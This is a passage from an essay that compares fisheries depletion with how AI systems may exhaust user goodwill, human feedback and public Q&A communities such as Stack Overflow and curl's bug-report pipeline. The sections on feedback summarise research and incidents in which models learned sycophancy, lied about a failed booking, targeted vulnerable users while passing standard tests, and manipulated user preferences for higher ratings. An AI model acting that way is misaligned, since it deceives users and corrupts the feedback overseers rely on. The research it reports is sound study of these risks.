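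Habit and a lack of alternatives may explain why people keep visiting. Goli and colleagues suggest that listening sessions often last as long as a commute, however many ads play. Facebook users can't easily take their friends to another site, and the 2026 experiment found little evidence that ads pushed people toward competitors. But if enough friends left, the site would become less useful to the users who stayed, much as an Allee effect makes a small fish stock less able to recover. Neither Facebook experiment could detect this, because each changed the ads for only a tiny share of users.

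Time on the site is also a poor measure of goodwill. In the nine-year experiment, users who saw ads spent 9.4 percent less time on Facebook than users who didn't, but both groups valued it about the same. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the ads may have led people to other sites. Dissatisfied users can also keep spending a lot of time on a site when they have nowhere better to go.

Facebook may already limit ads for the users most sensitive to them. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues estimated which users would react most strongly to ads, and found that the ad share of their feeds was nearly 2 percentage points lower. The average share was about 13 percent. A patient sole owner of a renewable stock would similarly harvest less where the stock is most sensitive. Users' small response to current ad loads therefore doesn't imply that they would tolerate any number of ads.

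### Clicks now or visits later

A recommender system chooses which videos, posts or products to show each person. If developers train it on immediate clicks, it ranks items by how likely the person is to click on them. If they also train it on whether the person returns later, an item gets credit for the visits that follow as well.

Suppose an app shows each user one video per daily visit. Users click on a sensational video 30 percent of the time and on a useful one 20 percent of the time. After being shown a sensational video, 90 percent of users return the next day, compared with 95 percent after a useful one. Users who don't return the next day never come back.

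A system trained on clicks picks the sensational videos, which earn 50 percent more clicks on the first day. But the average user then visits only 10 times and clicks 3 times in total, compared with 20 visits and 4 clicks for the useful videos. The useful videos overtake the sensational ones in total clicks on day 22, so a two-week test would favor the wrong system. A system that counts later clicks but discounts them by a factor γ below about 0.95 per day would also pick the sensational videos.

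A user's return is harder to learn from than a click because it comes late, after the user may have seen hundreds of items. The system therefore faces the same credit-assignment problem as an agent that overfishes for decades before a shortage. Google's ads team dealt with this by using its long-term studies to find short-term measures, such as ad quality, that predict how people will behave months later, and then optimizing the ads system for the predicted long-term result.

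The 2026 Facebook experiment includes a useful comparison on a live service, because choosing which ad to show someone is a recommendation problem. For 538 users, the extension replaced the ads Facebook had selected for them with the same number of ads Facebook had selected for other people. A control group of 445 users went through the same technical process but kept their own ads.

People clicked on fewer of the mismatched ads, but their use of Facebook didn't change significantly in the first six weeks. Over the full 19 weeks, they spent 13 percent less time there, or 1.7 minutes a day, and looked at 13 percent less content. A six-week test would have missed a loss about twice as large as the gain from hiding nearly all the ads. The experiment shows that the quality of recommendations can affect use after a considerable delay. It doesn't directly show what happens when developers switch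 from rewarding clicks to rewarding return visits, because it compares good matches with poor ones. The mismatched ads didn't detectably change how much money people wanted for giving up Facebook, although that estimate was imprecise.

Advertisers have less reason than a platform to care about these delays. *A pragmatic policy learning approach to account for users' fatigue*, a 2024 paper from the advertising company Criteo, explains that automated bidders usually maximize the immediate expected payoff from each ad rather than the payoff over the whole period. Each bidder also draws on the same user's patience as its rivals, whereas the platform is closer to a sole owner of it. PPC Land's *Google research shows ad auction model shift* describes a model in which advertisers consider one auction at a time while the platform plans for how today's ads will change users' later click rates.

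Planning can also improve the timing of ads. *Ads that Stick* (2025) models each ad as reducing a person's later engagement by an amount that depends on how strongly past ads still affect them. For a fixed number of ads, adapting the schedule to the person is often better than spacing the ads evenly or putting more at the beginning. On Pandora, the number of ads mattered much more than the schedule, though listeners slightly preferred short, frequent breaks to long ones.

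### Ads and engagement in AI assistants

*Position Auctions in AI-Generated Content* (2025) designs auctions for ads in AI-generated answers and considers two models of how users click on them. In one, the user compares all the ads and picks the most appealing. In the other, the user reads them in order and leaves after clicking on one. Both models predict clicks from the ads in the current answer, without tracking how those ads affect the user's willingness to click next time. That is enough to run a single auction, but an assistant optimized only for those clicks would treat attention as something that today's use can't reduce.

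The Google results suggest that poor ads in an assistant would teach people to ignore later ones. If the ads are part of the answer itself, people who learn to distrust them may also start to distrust the rest of the text. Search users can skip a separate block of ads and still use the results. These are extrapolations from search, though, and relevant ads might make an assistant more useful, as they apparently did in the search-engine experiment.

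An assistant can also drive away its users without any advertising, if its developers reward it for long conversations. Suppose a person brings it one question a week, which takes one message if the assistant answers completely and four if it answers in pieces. If 98 percent of users return each week after complete answers and 90 percent after partial ones, the average user sends 50 messages before leaving the assistant that answers completely and 40 before leaving the one that doesn't. But the complete answers take 80 weeks to produce as many total messages per user as the partial ones, and until then the assistant that gives partial answers appears more engaging.

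Rewarding an assistant when users return would correct this error, but it could still favor an assistant that people use out of habit or dependence, just as people can spend more time on Facebook without valuing it more. Users' ratings are another possible reward, but they also have weaknesses.

Assistants may also lose users more easily than Facebook does. Someone who uses a chatbot on their own has no network of friends to leave behind, and can ask a competitor's chatbot the same question. But a chatbot that remembers years of conversations might be hard to replace.

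Developers could measure the effect with Google's cookie-day design, which Hohnhold and colleagues expected to work outside advertising. One group would use a more engaging version of the assistant for a year, while each day a new random sample of ordinary users tried it for that day only. If the long-term group became less likely to return than the one-day users, the developer would know that the version was reducing the stock of willing users, even if conversations were getting longer. The developer would have to keep the same version running all year, which is difficult when companies replace their models every few months.

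## Human feedback that wears out

A developer can reward an assistant based on people's feedback about its output, rather than for long conversations or return visits. This feedback includes ratings, corrections, code reviews and bug triage (checking which reported faults are real). People may stop giving feedback because there is too much to judge, or their feedback may become less informative because the agent has learned to please them or has changed what they want.

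### Machine-written bug reports at curl

Some of the best evidence of overload comes from curl, a free program and library for transferring data, with perhaps thirty billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and other devices. Anyone can report a suspected security flaw, and the maintainers have to work out whether it is real. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder, wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) that a team of seven was receiving three or four reports a week.

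Language models fabricated many of the reports from that period. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg presents one that cited a function that doesn't exist and a crash that never happened. curl paid a bounty for genuine flaws, which gave people a reason to submit whatever a model produced. According to LWN, a news site covering free software, Stenberg tried a form that asked reporters to declare any use of AI, but people stopped admitting to it after three or four reports. Banned users could open new accounts. Public shaming helped, but not enough, and curl ended the bounty in January 2026.

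The reports improved even as their number grew. By April, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), curl was receiving about twice as many as in 2025, nearly all written with AI. Around 15 or 16 percent described confirmed vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024. Ending the bounty may have deterred people who only wanted money, but better models are probably the main reason for the improvement. Maintainers of more than 25 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, reported the same trend to Stenberg. He had asked informally on social media, so the replies don't show how common the trend is.

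### Accurate reports take longer to check

A maintainer can often dismiss nonsense quickly, but a plausible report takes hours or days to assess. Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* (May 2026) that he was spending almost all day on security reports, which were arriving at more than one a day. AI has made flaws much easier to find, but people still do most of the judging.

The reports can be very useful. Over about a year, engineers at the security company Aisle used AI tools to find 35 vulnerabilities that the curl project confirmed and published, more than any other group or person had found in curl. They also contributed several dozen code changes. In *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026), Stenberg has only praise for them and credits the skilled people who backed up the tools' findings.

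A scanning service run by Anthropic had more mixed results, which Stenberg describes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026). curl had signed up for it, and on November 5 received an email listing 45 supposed vulnerabilities. The maintainers classified them as follows:

| Verdict | Findings |
| --- | --- |
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The suggested fix for the last finding would have created the vulnerability that the finding described. Still, 41 of the 45 findings were real problems, so the feedback on curl's code was informative. But the service had labeled minor bugs as security flaws, which maintainers feel obliged to examine first. Almost two weeks later, 11 of the problems still needed fixing, and Stenberg was considering whether curl should stay in the program if the findings remained so trivial.

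The maintainers have adapted partly by using AI tools themselves to scan the code and review changes. After receiving about ten reports a day for several days in October, they made all but the most serious reports public so that more people could help assess them. Stenberg concedes in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that this doesn't reduce the work per report and gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw. The maintainers also reduced the limit on unfinished code changes to two per contributor at a time, according to Stenberg's weekly report for October 24.

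The computer scientist Donald Knuth has invited readers to report errors in his books for more than fifty years. In *Moratorium* (2026), he announced that he would not look at reports submitted after November 25, 2026 until he had posted an updated list of known errors for the book concerned. Readers using language models were finding errors faster than he could check them. In a random sample of recent reports, the vast majority repeated errors that others had already submitted, so checking a report would often have taught him nothing.

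### A closed season for maintainers

Overwork can deplete a reviewer's willingness to continue, which behaves more like a stock of fish than the reviewer's time does. If too many reports arrive, a backlog forms, but nobody can use up next week's hours in advance.

curl's maintainers gave theirs a chance to recover by refusing all vulnerability reports in July 2026, except from customers with paid support contracts. Stenberg writes in *What the bliss taught us* (2026) that they felt relieved within days and went back to work they had neglected and enjoyed. Several other projects also took time off. The maintainers feared a flood when they reopened, but only seven reports came in the first week, according to Stenberg's weekly report for August 8. This is one team's account of how it felt, but it is what the pond comparison would predict: people recovered when the harvest stopped.

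The comparison with open access also fits. Each sender may gain credit or safer software from a report, while the maintainers do the checking. A sender who holds back saves the maintainers little work, because others are running similar tools on the same code.

A steady stream of reports could also cause a collapse, the way a fixed fishing quota does. If seven reviewers share 70 reports, each has ten to check. If two quit, the remaining five have 14 each, which might lead another to leave. curl hasn't reached that point, since its maintainers still assessed all 45 of the scanner's findings in November. But by October, Stenberg described all the key maintainers as overloaded, so a month's rest had not solved the problem.

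### Approval that carries less information

Feedback can also lose its value while people give as much of it as ever. Suppose half of an assistant's answers are good, and users approve 80 percent of the good ones and 40 percent of the bad ones. An approved answer is then good two times out of three. If training makes the bad answers just as pleasing as the good ones, users approve 80 percent of both, and their approval no longer distinguishes good answers from bad. Overall approval has risen from 60 to 80 percent, so a developer who watches only that number will think the assistant has improved.

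OpenAI had a problem of this kind in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. For the update, OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Because the changes were combined, it is unclear how much the ratings contributed.

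Before the launch, OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but no formal test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead. It completed the launch on April 25 and began withdrawing the update three days later.

The user trial was a poor check because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the training. Cod scientists had a similar problem when they judged the stock by the catch rates of boats that were getting better at catching fish. The expert testers' judgments were closer to a research survey of the stock, since nobody had trained the model to please those testers in particular.

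### Learning which users to deceive

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied the problem under controlled conditions in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training. Other language models played users who talked to it and rated its replies. The researchers trained it toward the highly rated replies and away from the poorly rated ones, then repeated the process with new conversations.

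In one setting, a user asked the model to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to question whether the user should travel. In a setting about politics, it learned to agree strongly with whatever view the user seemed to hold.

In simulated therapy-like conversations, only 2 percent of users would reward the model for encouraging harmful plans, such as drug use. The model learned to recognize these users from cues in their descriptions and encouraged their plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, it scored about the same as before training. An average over all users would also hide the problem, because 98 percent of them received good advice.

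Two remedies had limited success. Adding safety examples to the training data made little difference to the harmful behavior, even when they made up as much as 75 percent of the data, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In the booking task, filtering stopped the trained model from lying about success, but the model then learned to steer people away from booking, which is harder to detect.

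Williams and colleagues found similar behavior in larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters. However, they used only simulated users, which they designed to reward bad behavior. The experiments are good evidence that models can learn to find and exploit such weaknesses where they exist, but they don't show how common those weaknesses are among real people.

Pausing ratings for a month would not help with the booking task. Rested users would still approve of a trip that the model had never booked, unless they saw the error message. "Corrupted signal" therefore describes the case better than "depletion." The agent's reward also rises as the ratings become less informative, whereas an agent that depletes its source ends up with smaller harvests. The booking agent is more like the fisher who lands the same fish repeatedly to collect more points.

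One problem can lead to the other, though, because users who discover that an assistant has lied to them may stop rating it or using it.

### Changing what people want

An agent can also raise its ratings by changing the people who give them. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a recommender system that developers judge by how well it predicts clicks. The system can score better by learning more about its users or by driving away the ones who are hard to predict.

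Such changes usually bring reward later, so a short-sighted agent, with a discount factor γ of 0, should have no reason to pursue them. Krueger and colleagues tested this with an agent that plays against its own previous move. Selfish play gives a higher immediate reward but lowers the reward in the next round. An agent with γ = 0 should therefore always play selfishly, and basic learning algorithms generally did.

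The researchers then trained several agents in parallel, periodically replacing the worst performers with copies of the best. Agents sometimes learned to give up reward in one round to benefit in the next, even though γ was still 0. The selection step compared results over a longer period, so it favored agents that happened to do this. In a simulated news service, the same kind of selection made users' interests shift earlier and faster. The researchers had built those shifts into the simulation, so the finding is only that selection increased them.

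A company might do something similar by accident if it trained each version of an assistant on immediate ratings, then kept whichever version had the most users after three months. This selection would favor long-term influence on users, even though nobody had set a long horizon.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this incentive with a user called Bob. An AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob initially hates them and rates the first one at minus 100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one at plus 100. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, converting him is the best policy whenever it plans more than two steps ahead.

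If the system stops, Bob returns to his original views, so in this example his judgment recovers like a renewable stock. But the system gains nothing by stopping, because Bob gives higher ratings while he is converted.

### Why patience isn't enough

A short-sighted agent ignores the goodwill it will need later. Planning further ahead gives it a reason to protect that goodwill, but also a reason to manipulate the people who supply it. Suppose the goodwill grows by at most 5 percent per step when the agent leaves it alone. By the rule for the slow-growing pond, the agent preserves some only if γ is above about 0.952. If the agent converts Bob, it loses 100 points once and gains 100 in every later step. If leaving him alone earns nothing, converting him increases the agent's total discounted reward at any γ above 0.5. So any agent patient enough to preserve the goodwill is also patient enough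 to manipulate Bob.

With other numbers, there is a safe range of γ. If manipulation initially lost the agent 100 times as much reward as it later gained per step, it would increase total discounted reward only above a γ of about 0.990. An agent with a γ between 0.952 and 0.990 would then preserve goodwill without manipulating anyone. But a developer would have to know both thresholds, which probably differ between users.

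A short horizon doesn't prevent manipulation if flattery or a lie earns a good rating immediately. Williams and colleagues trained their models over only one or two exchanges. When they tried horizons of up to ten exchanges, training became unstable and harmful behavior didn't increase much. The evidence that far-sighted agents are dangerous therefore comes mostly from theory and simple simulations, while the evidence against short-sighted agents includes a case from a real product.

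In its first response to the GPT-4o episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That should help if users tire of flattery, but it could also reward an assistant for making its users easier to satisfy.

A developer could instead judge everything by what the user wanted at the start. The system would then leave the original Bob alone, but if Bob had arrived as a conspiracy theorist, it would keep him one by continuing to show him conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. Each either rewards some undesirable influence or is so cautious that the best policy is often to do nothing.

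Feedback is harder to exploit when it comes from annotators who never talk to the assistant. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many annotators share. But developers have to pay annotators, while users rate answers for free.

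## Communities that produce the data

Language models also learn from text that people wrote for each other. Since 2008, volunteers have answered programmers' questions on Stack Overflow, a public website. AI developers trained language models on the answers, and programmers began to ask the models instead. The volunteers now get few new questions, so they publish few new answers for later models to learn from.

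AI developers could deplete the supply of people willing to ask and answer questions in public, but not the archive of existing posts. It does not follow that the developers themselves would lose anything.

Language models learned from Stack Overflow. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) notes that LLaMA, one of the last major models whose developers disclosed their training data, was trained partly on Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow. OpenAI signed a partnership with Stack Overflow in 2024.

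### Counting the questions

Anyone can count the site's questions with the Stack Exchange Data Explorer, a public tool for searching its database. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives these totals:

| Period | New questions | Monthly average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2,183,926 | 182,000 |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 | 155,000 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 | 111,000 |
| 2023 | 788,512 | 66,000 |
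| 2024 | 398,648 | 33,000 |
| 2025 | 108,981 | 9,100 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 | 1,800 |

Stack Overflow's busiest month was March 2014, with about 207,000 questions. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) lists 1,019 for August 2026, 969 for September and 808 for October up to the 24th. Stack Overflow (2017) reported in a blog post that it received over 8,000 questions on a typical day, a total that would take about eight months to reach at the September 2026 rate.

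Press figures for single months conflict. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow Went From 200,000 Monthly Questions To Nearly Zero* (2026) reported about 300 questions a month, apparently because it counted only the first days of January 2026. PPC Land gives 2,910 for the whole month. For December 2025, PPC Land gives 3,314, Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall* gives 3,862 and KIberblick gives 4,166. The Data Explorer leaves out deleted questions, so a month's count can shrink over time, but that can't explain why KIberblick's later count, from October, is higher than PPC Land's from August. These differences don't change the overall trend. Older questions have also had more time to be deleted, so the true decline is probably a bit steeper than the table suggests.

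### How much of the decline is due to AI?

Stack Overflow had already been shrinking for years when ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022. *I Forgot About the Website I Used to Live On*, an essay by a former contributor, dates the sustained decline to March 2018 and attributes it to strict moderation, under which newcomers' questions could be closed as duplicates within minutes. In April 2018, a Stack Overflow executive publicly admitted that too many people found the site hostile or elitist.

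From 2016 to 2022, the yearly number of questions fell by about 8 percent a year. It then fell by 41 percent in 2023, 49 percent in 2024 and 73 percent in 2025. If it had kept falling by 8 percent a year, people would have asked about a million questions in 2025 instead of 109,000.

The best evidence that ChatGPT caused the change comes from *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024), which compared Stack Overflow with four sites whose users had less reason or opportunity to switch to ChatGPT. Two served programmers in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was officially unavailable. The other two were for mathematics, which the free version of ChatGPT handled badly at the time.

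Within six months of ChatGPT's release, posts on Stack Overflow (questions and answers) had fallen by about 25 percent relative to comparison sites. The decline averaged 15 percent over the whole period, because people took up ChatGPT gradually. For questions alone it averaged 10 percent, with more statistical uncertainty. These figures are probably underestimates, because some people on the comparison sites must have switched to ChatGPT too.

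Bad moderation can't easily explain such a sudden gap. Poleg warns in *Questions Humans Still Ask* that a moderators' strike and changes to the site's policy on AI content make it hard to blame AI alone for the fall after 2022. That is fair for later years, but the strike began in June 2023, just after the study's data ended. Nobody has an equally good comparison for the period since then. The comparison sites stopped being useful because programmers in Russia and China gained access to capable models, and models became much better at mathematics.

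Han and colleagues note that Reddit, where people come more for conversation, had no decline comparable to Stack Overflow's, which suggests that people didn't simply lose interest in online communities. A software specialist quoted in Techzine thinks that engineers go to Reddit to talk with other humans but will accept a technical answer from a robot. However, Reddit's stability is weak evidence on whether AI or bad moderation caused Stack Overflow's decline, since people who disliked its moderators could have moved to Reddit.

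The decline may also reinforce itself, as in a fish stock with an Allee effect. Fewer questions give experts less reason to visit, and slower answers then discourage people from asking. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that experienced users cut back more on answering than on asking, perhaps because fewer people would see their answers. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) describes a University of Auckland study of 24,304 contributors, in which those with high reputations were disproportionately likely to leave. However, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found a smaller drop among people with over 100 posts (about 15 percent) than among those with 1 to 100 (about 22 percent).

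The decline sped up over time, as would be expected if it were self-reinforcing or if the spread of AI tools were causing it. The yearly totals aren't enough to distinguish these two causes. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share of surveyed developers using AI tools rose from 44 percent in 2023 to 62 percent in 2024 and 79 percent in 2025.

### Hard questions declined too

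Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found little sign in the first six months that the site was losing only its easy, repetitive questions, a loss that might have improved it. New posts received about the same mix of positive and negative votes as before. Later data show a clear change in the mix of questions.

Han and colleagues studied 2,272,334 questions in 30 programming languages, posted from two years before ChatGPT's release to three years after it. To measure difficulty, they took a random sample of 54,600 questions about Python, the most common language on the site. They checked a language model against questions on which four human judges agreed, then used it to sort the sample into three levels.

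| Level | Share before ChatGPT | Share three years later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | about 33% | about 7% |
| Intermediate | about 53% | about 35% |
| Advanced | about 15% | about 54% |

These are shares of a much smaller total. If the Python figures hold for the whole site, the number of advanced questions fell from roughly 16,000 in November 2022, when people asked 109,120 questions in all, to roughly 2,000 in December 2025. On the same assumption, basic questions fell more steeply, from roughly 37,000 to fewer than 300.

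All 30 languages lost questions, and the ones with the largest archives tended to lose the most. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found the same pattern earlier. This pattern makes sense if people switch to AI first where it has had the most material to learn from. It also means the contributors whose work was most useful for training were among the first to be displaced.

### Knowledge that moves into private chats

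Many of the missing questions are still being asked, but in private. When a programmer describes a bug to a chatbot, tries its suggestion and reports that it failed, the company running the chatbot may end up with a useful record, but other people don't. KIberblick gives the example of colleagues who each ask an AI agent the same question and get slightly different answers. In the past, one of them might have posted the solution for everyone.

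Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that the decline of a public forum helps the leading AI company, which can learn from its users while its rivals lose a public source of data. Each boat in an open fishery bears a small part of the damage it does, but an AI developer might gain from a forum's decline if it has enough private conversations to replace the lost data. Such a developer has no reason to protect the forum, however much it values future returns.

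### A model of knowledge collapse

In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026), Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar ask whether AI advice could destroy a community's shared knowledge altogether. In their model, a good decision requires both general and specific knowledge. General knowledge, such as how a disease works, is useful to everyone. Specific knowledge concerns one case, such as a particular patient's symptoms, and has no value without general knowledge.

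The same effort can produce a private benefit and add to public knowledge. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug gets a working system and also learns something that could help others. The model assumes that people consider only the private benefit when deciding how much effort to make, because each person's contribution to public knowledge is tiny.

The stock, X, is the precision of the community's general knowledge. From one period to the next it changes as follows:

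1/(next X) = 1/(X + E) + Σ²

E is the amount that everyone's effort adds to the stock of public knowledge, X. Σ² reflects how fast the world changes, for instance when new software versions make old answers wrong. If X is 5 and Σ² is 0.1, people have to add 5 units to keep X at 5. If they add nothing, X falls to about 3.3.

People benefit more from effort when general knowledge (X) is high, because it makes specific knowledge useful. An AI adviser reduces that benefit by supplying specific knowledge directly. Each person then sensibly makes less effort, and X falls for everybody who comes later.

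Whether X can collapse depends on the elasticity of effort, roughly the percentage by which people cut their effort when its payoff drops by 1 percent. If the elasticity is below 4, X settles at a single positive level, which is lower when AI is more accurate. If the elasticity is above 4, X shrinks to nothing once X is small enough.

The number 4 comes from comparing the effort people make with the effort needed to maintain X. When X is small, halving it reduces the effort needed to a quarter. The payoff from effort is proportional to the square root of X, so with an elasticity of 4, the effort people make also falls to a quarter. With an elasticity of 6, it falls to an eighth, which is too little to maintain X, so X keeps falling.

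### How the tipping point compares with a fishery's

When the elasticity is above 4 and the AI isn't too accurate, the model has a stable high level of knowledge and a tipping point below it. As the AI becomes more accurate, the high level falls and the tipping point rises. Eventually the two meet, and beyond that accuracy knowledge falls to zero from any starting level. A rising fishing quota has the same effect on the pond's stable stock and collapse threshold.

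The cause is different, though, because the AI in this model slows the regrowth of knowledge rather than removing it, while changes in the world make existing knowledge obsolete. The tipping point exists because people make less effort to learn when there is less shared knowledge. It therefore resembles an Allee effect more than the threshold created by a fixed quota.

Acemoglu and colleagues also work out a policy for a community in danger of collapse. A regulator first suspends all AI advice about specific cases, so that people go back to working things out and public knowledge recovers. Once public knowledge has passed the tipping point, the regulator allows the advice again but adds random noise to it, permanently capping its accuracy at the level that gives people the best results in the long run. No other policy that eventually settles on a constant limit does better.

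The moratorium is unnecessary for a community with plenty of knowledge, and it can't save one whose knowledge has fallen below a tipping point, because below that point knowledge keeps declining even without AI. Similarly, in the pond with an Allee effect, the fish population keeps shrinking once it drops below 200, even if nobody is fishing.

The case for this policy has several weaknesses. The policy maximizes average welfare over an endless future, so people's losses during the moratorium count for nothing, however long it lasts. The average-reward agent had the same problem with its first thousand years. The cap could also be close to the accuracy that causes collapse. When a community is very good at pooling its knowledge, the best accuracy approaches a fixed fraction of that level, which is at least 80 percent for elasticities above 4. A regulator would need to know the collapse point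 quite precisely, and would meanwhile be deliberately making medical and other advice worse.

The model is also purely theoretical and includes no estimate of the elasticity. Stack Overflow's decline shows that people readily stop posting in public, but they may still learn plenty, for example from a chatbot's explanation of a bug.

Acemoglu and colleagues relax some assumptions of their basic model, in which AI neither adds to general knowledge nor helps people share it. If better AI improves sharing, very accurate AI still drives the stock of general knowledge toward zero unless sharing improves fast enough to make up for the lost effort. Collapse also becomes less likely if people can contribute to public knowledge with little effort. For example, if halving their effort reduced their contribution by only 29 percent, the elasticity would have to exceed 8 for a small stock to shrink to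 nothing.

### Wikipedia and withdrawn access

Wikipedia has held up far better than Stack Overflow. PPC Land cites an 8 percent fall in human traffic over a year, though automated crawler traffic grew enough that total visits rose. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research by Lyu and colleagues (2025), who found that people read and wrote less on Wikipedia about subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute. Losing readers can harm an encyclopedia indirectly, because some readers become editors. Even before chatbots, search engines gave people less reason to visit by showing facts from Wikipedia in their own results.

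Smaller sites can disappear. Overfishing.org, a noncommercial reference site, closed after 21 years, and PPC Land blames the closure on the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results.

Contributors and site owners can also withhold their work or data. Stack Overflow's moderators went on strike in 2023 after the company privately told them to stop flagging AI-generated posts. According to the former contributor's essay, researchers who interviewed participants and read their messages traced the strike to years of worsening relations with the company, with AI as the final trigger.

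Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025 for allegedly training on its content without permission, and it sells access to its data. PPC Land reports that these sales brought in $36 million in one quarter, compared with $549 million from advertising. Reddit's executives have discussed whether supplying Google with data is still worthwhile, given how few visitors Google sends in return. Stack Overflow has less bargaining power because its contributors published under licenses that let anyone reuse their posts with attribution.

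A site that blocks crawlers or charges for access reduces how much data AI developers can collect, but its contributors may keep contributing as before. If they do, the developers have less access to a source that has not been depleted.

### Machine-written text in the source

The supply of text can also decline in quality while it grows. When developers repeatedly train models on the output of earlier models, the results tend to get worse, which researchers call model collapse. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compare it to making a photocopy of a photocopy.

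Model-written text contaminates the data rather than depleting it, because the amount of text grows but less of it carries new information. Contamination is most likely where nobody checks what the models write. Acemoglu and colleagues cite studies in which models' rewordings of human text made training more efficient, but collections written entirely by models could make the results worse. Stack Overflow banned AI-written posts soon after ChatGPT's release but enforced the ban imperfectly.

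### Do AI developers still need new human answers?

AI developers probably need these communities less than they used to for many programming questions, because they can have a model write code, run it against tests and reward whatever works. Acemoglu and colleagues give other examples of training with automatic checks, including games, formal proofs and the search for faster algorithms. In their model, a steady supply of machine-made knowledge keeps total knowledge from falling to zero, although better AI advice still lowers the level at which it settles.

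Coding models kept improving through 2025 and 2026 while new questions on Stack Overflow nearly disappeared, so the improvement can't have depended on a large flow of new questions there. But the models' developers still had the site's archive, newly written code and documentation, and their users' private chats, so this doesn't show that they could improve models without data from people.

Human answers are harder to replace when no test can settle the question. Two designs may both work today, but only someone who has maintained similar systems knows which will cause trouble in three years. Comments under old Stack Overflow answers often warned that a solution had stopped working in a later version. According to KIberblick, it is an open question whether models can learn enough from code and documentation alone to make up for the loss of such material on new software.

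AI agents might supply some of the data themselves. In a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), the company describes a trial service where agents share and verify solutions. It also says its human-checked answers still improve AI models, but it sells those answers and so has an interest in saying this. Reddit's licensing income is somewhat better evidence that AI developers value human writing, though some buyers may be paying mainly to avoid a lawsuit.

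People who want a public answer to a new programming question have clearly lost something, but it is unproven that AI developers have. One way to measure their loss would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with human questions and answers about software released since 2023 and one without. If the model trained without them did just as well on the problems users bring, AI developers would have little commercial reason to keep such communities alive.

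## Harvest rules, property rights and other limits

If nobody has a commercial reason to keep a source alive, someone has to limit the harvest. Fisheries managers have decades of experience with such limits, and some of these limits could also apply to AI systems.

### A target and a floor

A harvest control rule sets the allowed catch for each stock size. Many rules combine a target stock size with a lower limit at which fishing stops. Under constant escapement, the rule that a patient sole owner of the pond would follow, the target and the limit are equal.

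Reed (1979) showed in *Optimal escapement levels in stochastic and deterministic harvesting models* that leaving the same stock after each harvest remains the best policy when growth varies randomly from year to year, as long as the manager knows the current stock. In the pond with r = 0.5 and room for 1,000 fish, one agent always leaves 500, and another takes 125 a year, the most that average growth can replace. The pond holds 30 percent fewer fish than it normally would in the second year, and 30 percent more in the fourth.

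| Year | Growth | Catch, leaving 500 | Fish left | Catch, quota of 125 | Fish left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Average | 125 | 500 | 125 | 500 |
| 2 | Bad | 0 | 438 | 125 | 313 |
| 3 | Average | 61 | 500 | 125 | 295 |
| 4 | Good | 313 | 500 | 125 | 394 |
| 5 | Average | 125 | 500 | 125 | 388 |

Both agents catch about 625 fish in five years, but the quota leaves far fewer fish in the pond. If every later year is average, the agent with the quota runs out of fish in year 21. But constant escapement makes the catch swing between nothing and 313, which is hard on people with wages and loans to pay.

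### Counting matters more than the exact target

A slightly wrong target reduces the catch only a little. In this pond, leaving 400 fish instead of 500 lowers the average year's catch from 125 to 120. Miscounting the fish can do much more damage. If the target is 500 and the agent counts 900 fish when the pond holds 600, it takes 400 and leaves only 200.

Sethi, Costello and colleagues (2004), in *Fishery Management Under Multiple Uncertainty*, simulated a faster-growing fishery with random growth, inaccurate counts and boats that catch more or less than their quota. A large error could be up to 50 percent in either direction, a realistic range for fish counts. They compared the best constant escapement with the best policy of any kind.

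| Large errors in | Profit, best policy | Profit, constant escapement | Extinction risk over 50 years, constant escapement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 502 | 502 | 0% |
| Growth | 502 | 500 | 0% |
| Meeting the quota | 490 | 490 | 0% |
| Counts | 439 | 417 | 2% |
| All three | 433 | 306 | 57% |

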